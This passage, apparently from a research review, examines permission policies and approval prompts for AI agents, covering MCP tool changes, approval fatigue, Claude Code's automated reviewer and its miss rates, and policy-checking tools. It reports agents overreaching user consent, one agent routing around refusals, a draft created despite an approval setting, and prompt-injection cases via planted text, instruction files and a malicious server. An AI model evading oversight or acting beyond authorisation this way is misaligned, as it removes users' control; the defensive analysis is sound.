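*Tether* (2026) describes a policy language in which policy writers choose how to combine two policies. With "require", both must allow a call, and with "grant", one is enough. Suppose one policy allows payments of any size to known suppliers, and another allows payments of up to 900 to anyone. Combining them with "require" allows only payments of up to 900 to known suppliers, while "grant" also allows 5,000 to a known supplier or 800 to a stranger. A reviewer who read both policies carefully but misread that one word would be wrong about whether those last two payments are allowed.

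### Tools that change after approval

A policy can also stop working without anyone editing it. Suppose a rule allows the tool `execute_command` only if its `command` argument is on an approved list. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, an MCP server, that undermines this kind of rule. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument to the tool, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. The rule still checks the command's text, but the same text can do different things in different interpreters.

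Ameur and colleagues compared 604 successive releases of 39 MCP servers, dated January 2025 to September 2026, and found 1,197 changes to the arguments of existing tools. In 580 of these, every old call remained valid, so a developer checking that nothing had broken would have seen no problem. But 412 of the 580 also let the tool accept something it had not accepted before. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects security, such as one that controls where data goes. These changes were concentrated in a few servers, so they don't show how common the problem is across MCP.

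The researchers also examined eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them. Of the six whose behaviour they could determine, none requested new approval when a tool's arguments changed to allow something new. Requesting approval after every change to an existing tool would have produced 2,004 requests across the releases they studied, including 807 for changes to only a title or description. Their own method, which requests approval when the arguments allow something new or when it can't determine whether they do, would have produced 645. They acknowledge that even this many could lead people to approve requests without reading them.

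Renaming a tool can lift a ban on it without anyone noticing. According to GitHub (2025), its MCP server replaced `get_pull_request` and several related tools with one called `pull_request_read`. A policy that bans the old tools by name doesn't block the new one. If a policy instead lists the tools an agent may use, a renamed tool stops working and somebody notices.

The releases in Ameur and colleagues' study also added 907 tools, an average of 23 per server. A coarse rule that allows everything on a server would let an agent use each new tool immediately. A detailed list of permitted tools would block new ones until someone had considered them, so the longer policy is safer in this case.

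The same tool call can have different effects in different versions of a server. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's server. If an agent creates a repository and specifies only its name, version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. An administrator who reverted to version 1.3 to fix an unrelated fault could therefore cause an agent to publish code. A rule that requires the agent to set `private` to true would keep the repository private in both versions.

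A reviewer can't rely on the public MCP registry to reveal such changes, because it doesn't record tool definitions, so an addition like `shell` would not appear in it. The details it does record also change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes may be harmless, such as a reworded description.

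### What a reviewer can't see

Suppose a reviewer has to approve one new line in a policy:

> Add the research agent to the group `office`.

The new line names no tool. Elsewhere, one rule lets the `office` group read customer email, and another lets the research agent post on the company's public website. Together, the three rules allow the agent to publish customers' email. Each has a plausible purpose, and the reviewer would have to find all three to see the problem.

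Errico and colleagues point out that connecting two systems used to require engineers, who read both specifications and checked the systems' security. With MCP, a product manager can connect a data warehouse, email and customer support to one agent, often without anyone checking how data might move between them.

What an agent can do also depends on how the checks are arranged. If a call must pass both the agent's software and the provider, either can stop it. Al-Shaer and colleagues found that firewalls on the same path can conflict even when none has anomalies of its own. Similarly, an agent's software might mistakenly allow deletion while the provider's token forbids it. The mistake has no effect until somebody replaces the token, for an unrelated reason, with a broader one that allows deletion. The agent can then delete things even though its own policy hasn't changed.

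If an agent has two routes to the same data, such as a file tool and a browser, it can reach the data when either route allows it. Displaying the resulting permissions could help, but in Reeder and colleagues' test of file permissions, such a display alone raised accuracy by only 8.4 percentage points.

### Can any procedure find every leak?

Some policies include rules that allow changes to who has which rights. For example, an agent may be able to start a helper and give it access to a folder. An overseer would then want to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give somebody a right they shouldn't have.

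*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no general procedure can determine, for every policy, whether a right can leak. The paper represents a policy as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, subjects or objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it. A leak may be intentional, as when someone shares a file.

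Some policies are easy to check. Tripunitara and Li give an example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. The only command that grants this right requires the granter to own the file and already be able to read it, so no sequence of commands can give anyone the right. If the command required only ownership, Alice could grant the right immediately.

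The proof of the general result shows that the commands can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can carry out any computation. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's memory, its rights represent what the cell contains, and each command carries out one step. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every policy whether a right will leak. Tripunitara and Li corrected two other arguments in the 1976 paper, but this result still holds.

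The result doesn't mean that any particular policy is impossible to check. Harrison and colleagues said that it should not discourage people from verifying operating systems, but that they would have to consider individual or restricted cases. Several restrictions make the question answerable:

- **No rule changes rights.** The overseer can look up each right in the table. Many agent policies are like this as long as only a person can edit them.
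- **Nobody can create subjects or objects.** The table can't grow, so it has a limited number of possible states. With 3 agents, 10 objects and 2 kinds of right, it has 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 yes-or-no entries, which allow 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, combinations. A search would eventually finish but could take far too long.
- **Each command makes only one change.** Harrison and colleagues proved that a procedure exists for this case, but they considered it unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.
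- **Agents can pass on only part of what they hold.** The first grant then limits everything that follows, as with attenuated capabilities.

Policy languages also use restrictions to make other checks possible. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) notes that software can always find conflicts between access rules if each attribute has a finite number of possible values. In *Tether*, a policy can refer only to policies declared before it, so references can't form a loop and every check of a call finishes with an answer. Guaranteeing this is easier than showing that no right will ever leak.

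The simplest precaution is to prevent the agent from changing its own policy. Joshi recommends keeping saved approvals in a file that the model can't write to.

### When a wrongful refusal leads to "allow everything"

Rules that refuse too much can also leave an agent with too much access. Joshi describes a security change that hid files containing credentials, some by location and some by name. The change passed a security review that measured only what it blocked. A later check of ordinary work found that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read the settings file in the project's main folder. Projects stored in hidden folders also lost access to their own settings files.

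A developer in this position could look for the rule responsible and add an exception, but many programs have a mode that skips all approval requests, which is much quicker to switch on. In the programs Joshi tested that had such a mode, it also switched off the sandbox. A developer who uses it to get around one missing permission could therefore remove every other restriction as well.

It is unclear how often people do this. Joshi reports one case in which approval requests for harmless actions pushed people towards the permissive mode. The study of access-denied problems counted solutions that granted too much access, though these may not have granted full access. An administrator who loads every rule `audit2allow` suggests makes a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

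### An invented example with numbers

In a simple model with invented numbers, an agent can perform 300 operations, and its task needs 20 of them. Retreating to a blanket rule that allows everything would grant 280 operations the task doesn't need.

Suppose the overseer writes 300 rules, one for each operation, and each has an independent chance *p* of being wrong. A wrong rule allows an operation the task doesn't need or refuses one it needs. If *p* is 1%, the average over-grant is 280 × 0.01 = 2.8 operations, and the average under-grant is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

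The 300 rules contain three errors on average, while the blanket rule is a single decision. But each error affects only one operation, so the detailed policy is about 100 times better by this measure.

The result changes if a wrongful refusal can make somebody give up on the rules. The chance that all 20 necessary permissions are right is (1 − *p*)²⁰, so the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is

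> 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.182.

Suppose that half the time, any such refusal leads somebody to allow everything. The chance of this is 0.182 ÷ 2 = 0.091, and the expected over-grant becomes

> 0.909 × 2.8 + 0.091 × 280 ≈ 2.5 + 25.5 = 28.

At an error rate of 4%, the chance of a wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.558, so the chance of allowing everything is 0.279. Without that retreat, the average over-grant would be 280 × 0.04 = 11.2. With it, the figure is

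> 0.721 × 11.2 + 0.279 × 280 ≈ 8.1 + 78.1 ≈ 86.

The table gives the expected over-grant under other assumptions. The columns show how likely someone is to allow everything after at least one wrongful refusal.

| Error rate per rule | Never | 10% | 50% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 7.8 | 28 | 53 |
| 4% | 11 | 26 | 86 | 161 |

The averages combine two different outcomes. With a 1% error rate and a 50% chance of retreat, about 91% of policies would over-grant 2.8 operations on average, and the other 9% would over-grant all 280.

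The model also assumes that an error in one rule doesn't affect other rules. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody puts a broad permission at the top of the list, where it overrides every refusal. Even if nobody retreats, this raises the expected over-grant from 2.8 to about 5.6.

In this model, 300 rules can never do worse than the blanket rule, because allowing everything is the worst possible result. A more realistic alternative is a set of moderately coarse rules. Suppose the overseer writes ten rules that each cover 30 operations, and the 20 necessary operations fall into three of these bundles. Without errors, this policy over-grants 90 − 20 = 70 operations. With errors and a 50% chance of retreat, the two policies compare as follows:

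| Error rate per rule | 300 separate rules | Ten bundles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 75 |
| 4% | 86 | 89 |
| 5% | 99 | 93 |

At a 5% error rate, the bundles over-grant less because only three rules have to be right for the work to continue, compared with 20 in the detailed policy. If nobody retreated, the detailed policy would over-grant less at any error rate below 50%. Under these assumptions, the case for coarser rules therefore depends on how people react to refusals. The exact crossing point matters little because it depends on how well the bundles fit the task and on the assumption that a rule for 30 operations is as easy to get right as a rule for one. The model also counts every operation equally, although permission to delete a database matters far more than permission to read its name.

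### Does complexity only expose hidden decisions?

Someone could object that detailed rules don't create most of these problems. Writing "allow everything" is also a decision about all 300 operations, and it grants 280 that the task doesn't need. Nobody counts those 280 as mistakes, because no rule mentions them. A shadowed payment limit at least shows that somebody wanted a limit, whereas a policy with only the broad permission doesn't.

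This objection is right about counting errors. Deleting the shadowed rule would improve the policy's score on Al-Shaer and colleagues' test without changing what the agent can do. Likewise, a blanket permission for a server covers every new tool without producing an anomaly.

An ineffective rule can make a company less safe by changing what the overseer does. An overseer who knows that the agent can pay anyone any amount might not let it read email from strangers. An overseer who has read the rule "refuse payments above 900" might see no need for that precaution, even though the rule doesn't change what the agent can do.

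Coarse rules can mislead people too. Google's "read-only" scope, for example, covers 61 methods classed as making changes. In either case, reading the policy isn't enough to find out what it does. An overseer could discover the shadowed limit by having the agent attempt a payment of 901 in a test account.

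## Do people decide better through standing rules or individual approvals?

When a policy sends a tool call to a person for approval, they get an approval prompt, where they can allow or refuse the call before it runs. The number of prompts depends largely on how narrow the standing permissions are.

Suppose a coding agent runs 60 commands while it fixes a build. Thirty run a code formatter, 20 run Python scripts and 10 do other things. With no standing permissions, the developer answers 60 prompts. A rule that allows the formatter cuts this to 30. A second rule that allows any Python command cuts it to 10, but a Python script can do almost anything the developer's account can, so this rule permits much more than the 20 individual approvals it replaces.

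Many developers choose broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the people who run Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from a command line had written a rule that allowed some commands without a prompt. It also reports that 43% had a rule such as "any Python command", though it's unclear whether that means 43% of all these users or of those who had written a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval prompts.

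### One decision per app

Before installing an app, Android users used to see a list of the permissions it requested and could either accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people noticed and understood this list. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported that only 17% of the participants in their laboratory experiment looked at the permissions during installation, and that 42% didn't know permissions existed.

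*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, 2015) describes a field study of 36 Android users. At least 80% would have liked to block at least one request for data, and participants considered more than a third of all requests invasive.

Android later switched to asking when an app needs access, which makes the reason easier to see but produces more prompts. Wijesekera (2017) warned that people who see many low-risk prompts may stop paying attention to the serious ones. That study followed 131 users to see whether a phone could predict their decisions and ask only when necessary. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that makes similar predictions for agents.

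### What a 93% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Anthropic linked this to approval fatigue, in which people face so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users review prompts carefully. Suppose 70 of 1,000 prompts are for actions the user doesn't want. A careful user who refuses only those 70 approves 93% of the prompts, and so does a careless user who approves all 70 but refuses 70 harmless actions. Distinguishing between them requires knowing which actions should have been refused.

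In August, Anthropic reported that users accepted 97% of approval prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. Users therefore don't accept everything they see, but the difference doesn't show that they were wrong to approve the prompts, because a plan gives a developer much more to disagree with than a routine command does.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which one approval prompt had a known right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

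This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93% figure. Progent simulated a user who approves everything, which is close to how these testers behaved. But the testers weren't protecting their own code, so developers at work might be more attentive. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that people don't have to interrupt.

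Studies of ordinary work suggest the same. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful with permission prompts over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. The agents' code may have improved, but habit explains the effort reviewers put into their comments better than growing trust does.

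Some prompts also don't give even a careful reader enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let every action run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

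### Claude Code's automated reviewer

Anthropic introduced auto mode to reduce approval fatigue. In this mode, a second language model reviews the agent's riskier actions. File reads, edits inside the project folder and actions covered by the user's narrow rules run without this review. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as "any Python command", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

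The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions before blocking any. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

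Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

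In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where it missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't review edits inside the project folder. Those tasks were much harder to judge than normal work, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's.

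Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Yan's comparison of three designs

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Yan preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had given the assistant. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

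One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model had referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set one of Yan's "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Result | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
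|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between standing rules and the model's review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably reduce the total time.

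The rules gave little protection because most of them decided nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 overreach actions in all, seven for each person:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 |
| Never | 31 | 0 |

People had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out. Replacing every "allow" with "never" would have prevented only the other 15.

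The standing-rules group was also more likely to approve the same overreach when asked:

| Overreach action | Approved when deciding every action | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy a lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

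Part of this gap could arise because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no prompt. This can't explain all of it, because even if the group had been prompted for the other 46 actions and refused every one, it would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

### Why people chose "ask"

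For three of the four categories, "ask" was a sensible choice because each contained both necessary actions and overreach. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the $35 ride to the airport that the user needed, while an "allow" rule would have permitted the unwanted lounge pass. A spending limit wouldn't have helped, since the ride cost more than the pass or the other unwanted purchase, a $12 insurance policy. The rule would have needed to refer to the payment's purpose.

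Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Participants didn't know in advance what would come up that day, and those who chose "ask" may have wanted to be able to approve some requests.

Before the simulated day, participants also said how they would want the assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an overreach action but later set a rule that led to a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds once they saw the details. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection they had.

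The study has several limits. It was a simulation with no real money or private data at stake. The four categories were broad, and narrower ones might have led people to choose "ask" less often. Yan had also fixed in advance which rule covered each action and which actions the model would refer, so errors in labelling tools could not affect the results. The designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

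Yan later recruited more people for the standing-rules group only, which weakens the random assignment. The extra recruitment doesn't explain the result, because the gap between standing rules and approving every action was 25.0 points among the 94 people in the original randomised sample, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

The short session probably favoured individual approvals. Eighteen prompts take a couple of minutes, and more than a third of them involved overreach. Someone who answers hundreds of mostly harmless prompts each week may be much less alert, as Anthropic's test suggests. Yan's study therefore doesn't show that approving every action would remain the safest of the three designs over months of use.

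### What a prompt needs to show

A person can use context only if the prompt provides it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a case in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both acceptable, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

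Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person 12 requests to judge, half of them unsafe. Each group saw a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
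| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but the difference was too uncertain to tell. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. Few people would spend half a minute on each of a hundred prompts, so detailed prompts are practical only if standing rules cover most routine decisions.

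### The choices users actually get

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Codex let users turn its automated reviewer on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

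Some settings didn't do what their names suggested. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude inferred permission from the user's request and created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. They also found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. These products change quickly, so some of this may no longer be true.

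Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those six allowed changes only between sessions. A standing rule is much riskier if the user can't correct it after seeing what it permits.

### Decisions to settle in advance

A standing rule works best when the answer doesn't depend on the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. A standing rule denying that access wouldn't block anything these practitioners would have approved. By contrast, 98% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, and 81% if it had clear limits.

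Deletion depends much more on the circumstances. While 69% were less willing to allow it, only 23% would never do so. Interviewees considered whether the task called for the deletion and whether they could restore the file from a backup. Together with Yan's and Hossain and colleagues' results, this suggests a rough division:

| Decision | When to make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read files in one project | In advance: allow | Little harm follows if the agent can't send them elsewhere |
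| Use administrator rights | In advance: never | Few ordinary tasks need them |
| Buy something or message a new contact | When it arises | The answer depends on what the user asked for |
| Delete a file that has no backup | When it arises | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Send out a file the agent has assembled | When it arises, with the file's history | The request alone doesn't reveal what is in it |

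The number of prompts is a poor measure of whether such a division works. In Yan's study, the model's review and the standing rules led to almost the same number of prompts (10.0 and 10.9), but 54% of overreach was blocked in one group and 40% in the other. An overseer would learn more from the share of unwanted actions stopped and the share of necessary work completed.

Software shouldn't automatically turn repeated approvals into a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues point out that these approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. Yan suggests that the software could instead propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one frequent recipient, and let the user confirm it.

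A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route complied with the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object only to opening that file, or may not want the agent to obtain the password at all. A prompt that offers only "allow" and "deny" can't record which they meant.

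## Can software write and check detailed rules?

People write poor rules and tire of approval prompts, so it would help if software could do some of the work. To some extent, software can now propose a policy, test whether the policy grants permissions the agent doesn't need, and prove that the policy never allows a certain kind of call. But a proof that a policy meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right, and somebody still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do.

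### Calculating a small set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works out which OAuth scopes an agent needs. The agent first submits a plan listing its calls. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call, calculates the minimal set that covers the plan, and prompts the user to grant any that are missing. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and forwards only the calls that the granted scopes allow.

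MiniScope arranges a provider's scopes in a hierarchy, with one scope below another if it allows only some of the same methods. Each scope *v* has a cost based on how many methods it allows. If *x*ᵥ is 1 when the program chooses scope *v* and 0 when it doesn't, the program minimises

> the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ over all scopes,

on condition that at least one chosen scope allows each call in the plan.

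Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can miss the narrowest choice for the whole plan. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A allows the first call and 4 other methods, scope B allows the second call and 5 others, and scope C allows both calls and 6 others. Picking separately gives A and B, whose method counts add up to 5 + 6 = 11, while C allows only 8. Google Calendar has many choices of this kind, because 24 of its 37 methods are each allowed by scopes on different branches of the hierarchy.

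If the costs are simple counts, though, the formula counts shared methods twice. If A's 4 other methods are all among B's 5, then A and B together allow only 7 methods, one fewer than C, but the program still chooses C. Xu also notes that the paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique.

Ranking scopes by the number of methods they allow also ignores what data they cover. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events and another for reading only public events. MiniScope's hierarchy ranks the public one as broader because it allows more methods. For a plan that only looks up a public event, the program could therefore choose the scope that also covers private events.

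Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real services, such as Gmail and Slack. When they asked language models to choose the scopes, commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. The gap was often small in practice, as GPT-5's choices allowed only 3% to 12% more methods on average. Because MiniScope's own formula defined the right answer, the test shows how well the models minimised that formula, not how well either method served users.

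The calculation is useful for auditing. The actions in ChatGPT's Gmail connector were all read-only, but the connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods, including ones for changing and deleting mail. Scopes that allowed 32 methods would have been enough. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the connectors for ChatGPT and Claude.

Users still have to approve the scopes. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, they had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Their attention matters because the agent that wrote the plan may have read planted text. If an email tells the agent to delete messages, MiniScope calculates the smallest scope for deleting messages and asks the user to grant it.

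### Generating manifests from code

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each MCP server come with a manifest listing the files, network addresses and other resources it needs. The idea comes from Android apps, which declare their permissions. Software generates the manifest from the server's source code, then runs the server in a sandbox that enforces it.

Bühler and colleagues collected 296 popular servers and sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' developers. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. However, developers may be more likely to notice a missing permission than an unnecessary one, because only a missing permission would break their server.

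A manifest generated from code describes what the server does, which may not be what it should do. If a server's code uploads private files, an accurate manifest will request access to those files and to the network, and somebody then has to notice that the request is unreasonable.

The sandbox can still stop behaviour that the manifest leaves out. One malicious server in the paper is presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps but sends its requests to an attacker's address. The code assembles that address from a list of numbers, so a person skimming it would see only Google's address. If the manifest named only Google's address, the sandbox would block the connection.

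### Choosing from a menu of policies

A language model may do better if it only has to choose from policies that people have already written. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for agents that control a web browser. A shop's developers might write policies such as "view the cart" and "buy if the total is at most *X*". The model picks the policies needed for the user's task and fills in *X*, and the user confirms the result. A browser extension then checks the requests that the browser sends to the shop rather than the agent's clicks, because the same click can mean different things on different pages.

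Three frontier models from 2025 picked exactly the right policies for 201 to 207 of 209 tasks. They were a little less reliable when they also had to fill in values, getting everything right in 31 to 36 of 37 tasks. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to make them clear, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary requests.

The mistakes went in both directions:

- **Too narrow.** The user asked for a new board of saved products and then for a change to its name. The model allowed the agent to create the board but not to rename it.
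- **Too broad.** For requests to create a GitHub repository, a model could add permissions for optional steps, such as writing an introductory file, that the user hadn't mentioned.
- **Both at once.** The user wanted a sofa costing less than $300 on a wishlist. The model allowed the agent to put a sofa in the shopping cart, with a price limit, but not on the wishlist.

There isn't always a clear least-privileged choice when a site's policies form a partial order, in which some policies include others, although Meng and colleagues say there is. Two policies in a partial order can be incomparable, like the two BigQuery scopes.

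Somebody also has to maintain the menu by listing which web requests correspond to which actions and updating the list when the site changes. The researchers did this by hand for 51 GitLab operations. They expect each site's developers to do it, much as they already write documentation for programmers.

### Removing one permission at a time

Testing can find permissions that a task doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies such testing to instruction files for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. In its example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the file includes an instruction to upload an archive to another computer first. A language model translates this instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, run the copying program `scp`, and connect to the other computer.

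Aletheia runs the task once with all the permissions and then once more for each permission, with only that one removed, so a file that requests *n* permissions needs *n* + 1 runs. Every run starts with the same copy of the project and the same instruction file. Ordinary software tests then check the finished code.

Let *A*(*C*) be the set of operations that the full configuration *C* allows, and let *C*⁻ᵖ be the same configuration without permission *p*. Aletheia reports *p* as unnecessary for the task if both runs pass the tests and

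> *A*(*C*⁻ᵖ) ⊊ *A*(*C*),

meaning that removing *p* really did take something away. Without this condition, overlapping permissions would give false results. If the agent can read the whole folder anyway, removing its permission to read the archive changes nothing, and a successful run shows nothing about whether it needed the archive.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia, using GPT-5.5, on 314 malicious instruction files and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all the malicious files and 3 of the harmless ones. On the harmless files, a check took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

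This result is impressive, but the researchers tested every file on the same small task, renaming a function. Hardly any extra access could help with that task, which made the attacks easy to detect. It should also have made false alarms more likely, since a harmless instruction to publish a release is just as unnecessary for renaming a function. The paper doesn't report how many of the harmless files contained instructions that needed more access than the task already had, so the low false-alarm rate is hard to interpret.

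An overseer who wanted to trim an agent's permissions this way would need many more tasks. Suppose one task in 100 needs a certain permission. A random sample of 20 tasks would include no such task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 299 tasks. At Aletheia's averages for a harmless file, 299 checks would cost about $66 and take nearly four hours if run one after another. Even then, the sample might not include emergencies, such as undoing a failed release, when a missing permission would do the most harm.

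An overseer also can't safely remove every permission that the test reports as unnecessary. If an agent has two editing tools that can each rename the function, the task succeeds when either one is removed, so Aletheia would report both as unnecessary, but the task may fail if both are removed. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary either, because the agent can fail for unrelated reasons.

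### Proving that a rule always holds

A test covers only the runs somebody tried, whereas a proof can cover every possible call. Progent's solver, for example, can show that a new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Amazon designed its policy language, Cedar, with restrictions that make this kind of analysis possible. Suppose a shopping agent has two rules and the software refuses anything they don't allow:

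> 1. Allow a purchase if the total is at most 50.
> 2. Allow a purchase if the total is at most 200 and the seller is on the approved list.

The overseer wants to know whether the agent could ever spend more than 50 in one purchase from a seller who isn't on the list. An analyser searches for such a purchase that at least one rule allows. Rule 1 can't allow it because the total is above 50, and rule 2 can't because the seller isn't on the list, so the rules allow no such purchase. If the author had written "or" instead of "and" in rule 2, the analyser could have found a counterexample, such as a purchase of 150 from an unknown seller.

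The proof doesn't show that the rules match what the user wanted. Meng and colleagues point out that an agent with a $50 limit could check out two carts of $49 each. Each purchase would be within the limit, even if the user had meant to spend no more than $50 in total.

### From English to enforced rules

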